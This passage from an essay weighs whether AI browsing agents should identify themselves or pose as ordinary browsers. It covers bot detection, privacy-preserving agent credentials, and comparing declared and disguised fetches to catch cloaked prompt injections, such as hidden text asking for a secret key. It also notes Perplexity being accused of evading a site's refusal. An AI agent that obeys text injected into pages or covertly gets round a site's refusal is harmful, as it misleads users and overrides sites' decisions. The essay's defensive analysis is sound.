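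An attacker who relies on behaviour can't choose the first page this way, because the agent hasn't done anything yet, but can watch the agent there and make a later page hostile. Blending in therefore protects an agent best when it reads one page and leaves. It gives less protection to an agent that fills in a form and goes on to a checkout, where the agent may be about to use the user's card.

A site that detects a disguised agent may also feed it false information, which can be worse than refusing it. Lee and Elmore describe a planned "poison" option for Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth that would show unwanted bots fake prices or stock levels, for example. If a site mistook a disguised shopping agent for a scraper, the agent could give its user false prices, one of the harms it had blended in to avoid. Another planned option would block, challenge or admit suspected bots at random, so that their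 developers couldn't work out the rules.

Even a perfect disguise doesn't protect an agent from an injection that a site shows to everyone, for example in a product review.

Agents that blend in also affect people who don't use agents. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports that bots make about 57% of web requests by Cloudflare's count. It also reports that the company's new tool, Precursor, monitors a visitor's whole session instead of checking once, so it has to monitor people to find the bots among them. According to Lee and Elmore, Precursor made 206 million evaluations in one 24-hour period on more than 73,000 customer domains. If such checks stop working, Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing any content, which would end offers such as three free articles a month.

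Disguised agents are only partly responsible for stricter checks, since scrapers and fraudsters would give sites reason enough to check their visitors. One more disguised agent makes almost no difference to how strict the checks are, but its developer gets the whole benefit of better access, while everyone who uses the web shares the burden of the checks. Zhu and colleagues mention login failures among the harms that platforms' defences cause to real users. They see this as a reason for agents to become harder to detect, but that would probably lead platforms to check people more.

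### Identifying the agent without naming the user

Privacy is a good reason not to declare too much, but an agent can be accountable without publishing its user's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there is a legal need, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They acknowledge that the intermediary would still have to collect data that could leak, and that fear of exposure could discourage whistleblowers.

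Other proposals limit what the agent reveals. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an agent profile made up of a unique identifier and any other attributes the agent chooses to disclose. A shop might learn the agent's spending limit but nothing about its owner. The shop could still use the identifier to link the agent's visits, so the agent would be pseudonymous, not fully anonymous.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) criticises the industry for treating "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. It cites a national identity system for agents in China as evidence that accountability doesn't require revealing identities. The system uses split knowledge, which generally means dividing a secret so that no single party holds all of it. How well this protects users depends on who can recombine the pieces and how easily.

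Pattison and colleagues propose a simpler rule: on pages that a person could read anonymously, an agent should be able to show that someone has authorised it without saying who. This would protect the user's identity, but an attacker would still learn that the visitor is an agent.

If people and agents presented the same kind of credential, it wouldn't help an attacker single out agents. TechSpot (2026) describes PACT, the protocol that Cloudflare is developing with browser makers, as a way to tell a site whether traffic should be welcome, which is a different question from whether the visitor is human. But a shared credential also wouldn't help a site that wanted to charge agents or keep them out of a support group. Better cryptography can't remove this conflict, because a dishonest site could recognise agents by any method that an honest site could use.

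### Declaring and checking the page

An agent could declare itself and still check that it gets the same page a person would. Chen and colleagues recommend this for AI services that answer questions from the web. The service would fetch the page under its own name, fetch it again as an ordinary browser, and flag any text that appeared only in the first copy. It could then ignore that text or tell the user about it.

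This comparison would have caught the TIME advertisements and SPLX's résumé. It would also have caught the request for a secret key in Zychlinski's test, but only if it took place before the agent acted on the page.

The check at least doubles the number of requests, and two copies of a page are often not enough to tell ordinary changes from deliberate ones. A third visit helps, but every page then takes three requests, which adds to the load on sites whose operators already complain about traffic from AI systems.

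A service could save money by checking only some visits. If it checks a random share *p* of its visits to a page, the chance that it has checked at least once after *n* visits is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the service checks 1% of visits, the chance that it has checked a given page at least once is 63% after 100 visits and 95% after 300. A service with millions of users would soon discover a popular page that always cloaks, but users who visited before the first check would have had no protection. If only a few agents visit a page, the service might never check it.

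The method works best on public pages that an agent only reads. A browser that isn't logged in can't see the user's account page, and no service should book a flight twice to compare the confirmations. Prices are also hard to check, because a site may quote two visitors different fares a minute apart for ordinary reasons.

The check also works only if the service doesn't identify itself on the second visit. If it did, the site would send the same page again and the copies would match. They would also match if an attacker recognised the second visit and sent it the agent's version. An AI service that promised always to identify itself would have to make an exception for these checks.

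Such an exception is easier to defend if the service uses the second copy only for comparison. If a site refuses the declared agent and the service answers from the browser's copy, the service is doing what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of. It could avoid this by checking only pages that the site has already agreed to serve to its agent. Some sites would probably still object, since their terms may forbid any automated visit that hides that it is automated.

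Outside audits need far fewer undeclared visits, because one audit can serve every AI company and its users. They also take little time and computing power. Chen and colleagues made the 354,204 requests in their main survey in about two hours on one 16-core computer. Zychlinski proposes that security services run crawlers to look for cloaking. But an audit covers a page only on the day of the visit, so it is better at detecting lasting practices, such as TIME's advertisements, than an attack that runs for a few hours.

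An auditor would also miss pages reserved for an AI company's verified agents, unless the company ran part of the audit itself or let the auditor use its systems. Intermediaries such as Cloudflare could in principle compare the pages they already pass to agents and to people, without extra visits to the site. But the sites are their customers, and some pay for tools that deliberately show bots something different.

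### Different answers for different parties

For users, the best choice depends on the task. Someone reading about an illness has good reason to want an agent that reveals no more than a browser would. Someone whose agent shops while logged in has less to gain from hiding it, because the shop already knows whose account it is and may close the account if it detects the agent. According to Pattison and colleagues, a product head at X threatened to ban users who experimented with this kind of automated access. Users of agents that can spend money should care more about limits on what the agent can do than about how it presents itself, since neither declaring nor blending in stops a prompt injection that every visitor receives.

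Large AI companies have the strongest reasons to verify their agents' identity. They can afford the addresses and keys, sites already let at least one of their fetchers through, and one company's disguised traffic can affect how sites treat everyone. They are also the most attractive targets for agent-only attacks, because one hostile page can reach many users of the same product. They therefore have the most reason to compare the pages their agents receive with those a browser receives, and each company is the only one that can check pages served only to its own agents.

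A small developer has a harder choice. Most sites would probably admit its agent under a new name, but perhaps not once the name became well known. Signing requests would help only where a site or its intermediary recognised the signature and decided to trust it. Until that is common, a small developer can often get better access by letting its agent identify itself as Chrome, and it would be unreasonable to expect many to give that up without some benefit in return.

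Sites gain most when agents declare themselves, and a site's rules affect how many do. A site that refuses every declared agent will still receive agents, but only the ones that hide. A site that wants agents to declare themselves has to treat those that do better than disguised ones, for example by accepting signatures, publishing its rules and slowing heavy users down before blocking them. Pattison and colleagues would add legal pressure. They suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat it as deceptive for a platform to sell a subscription and then secretly block or degrade the subscriber's agent.
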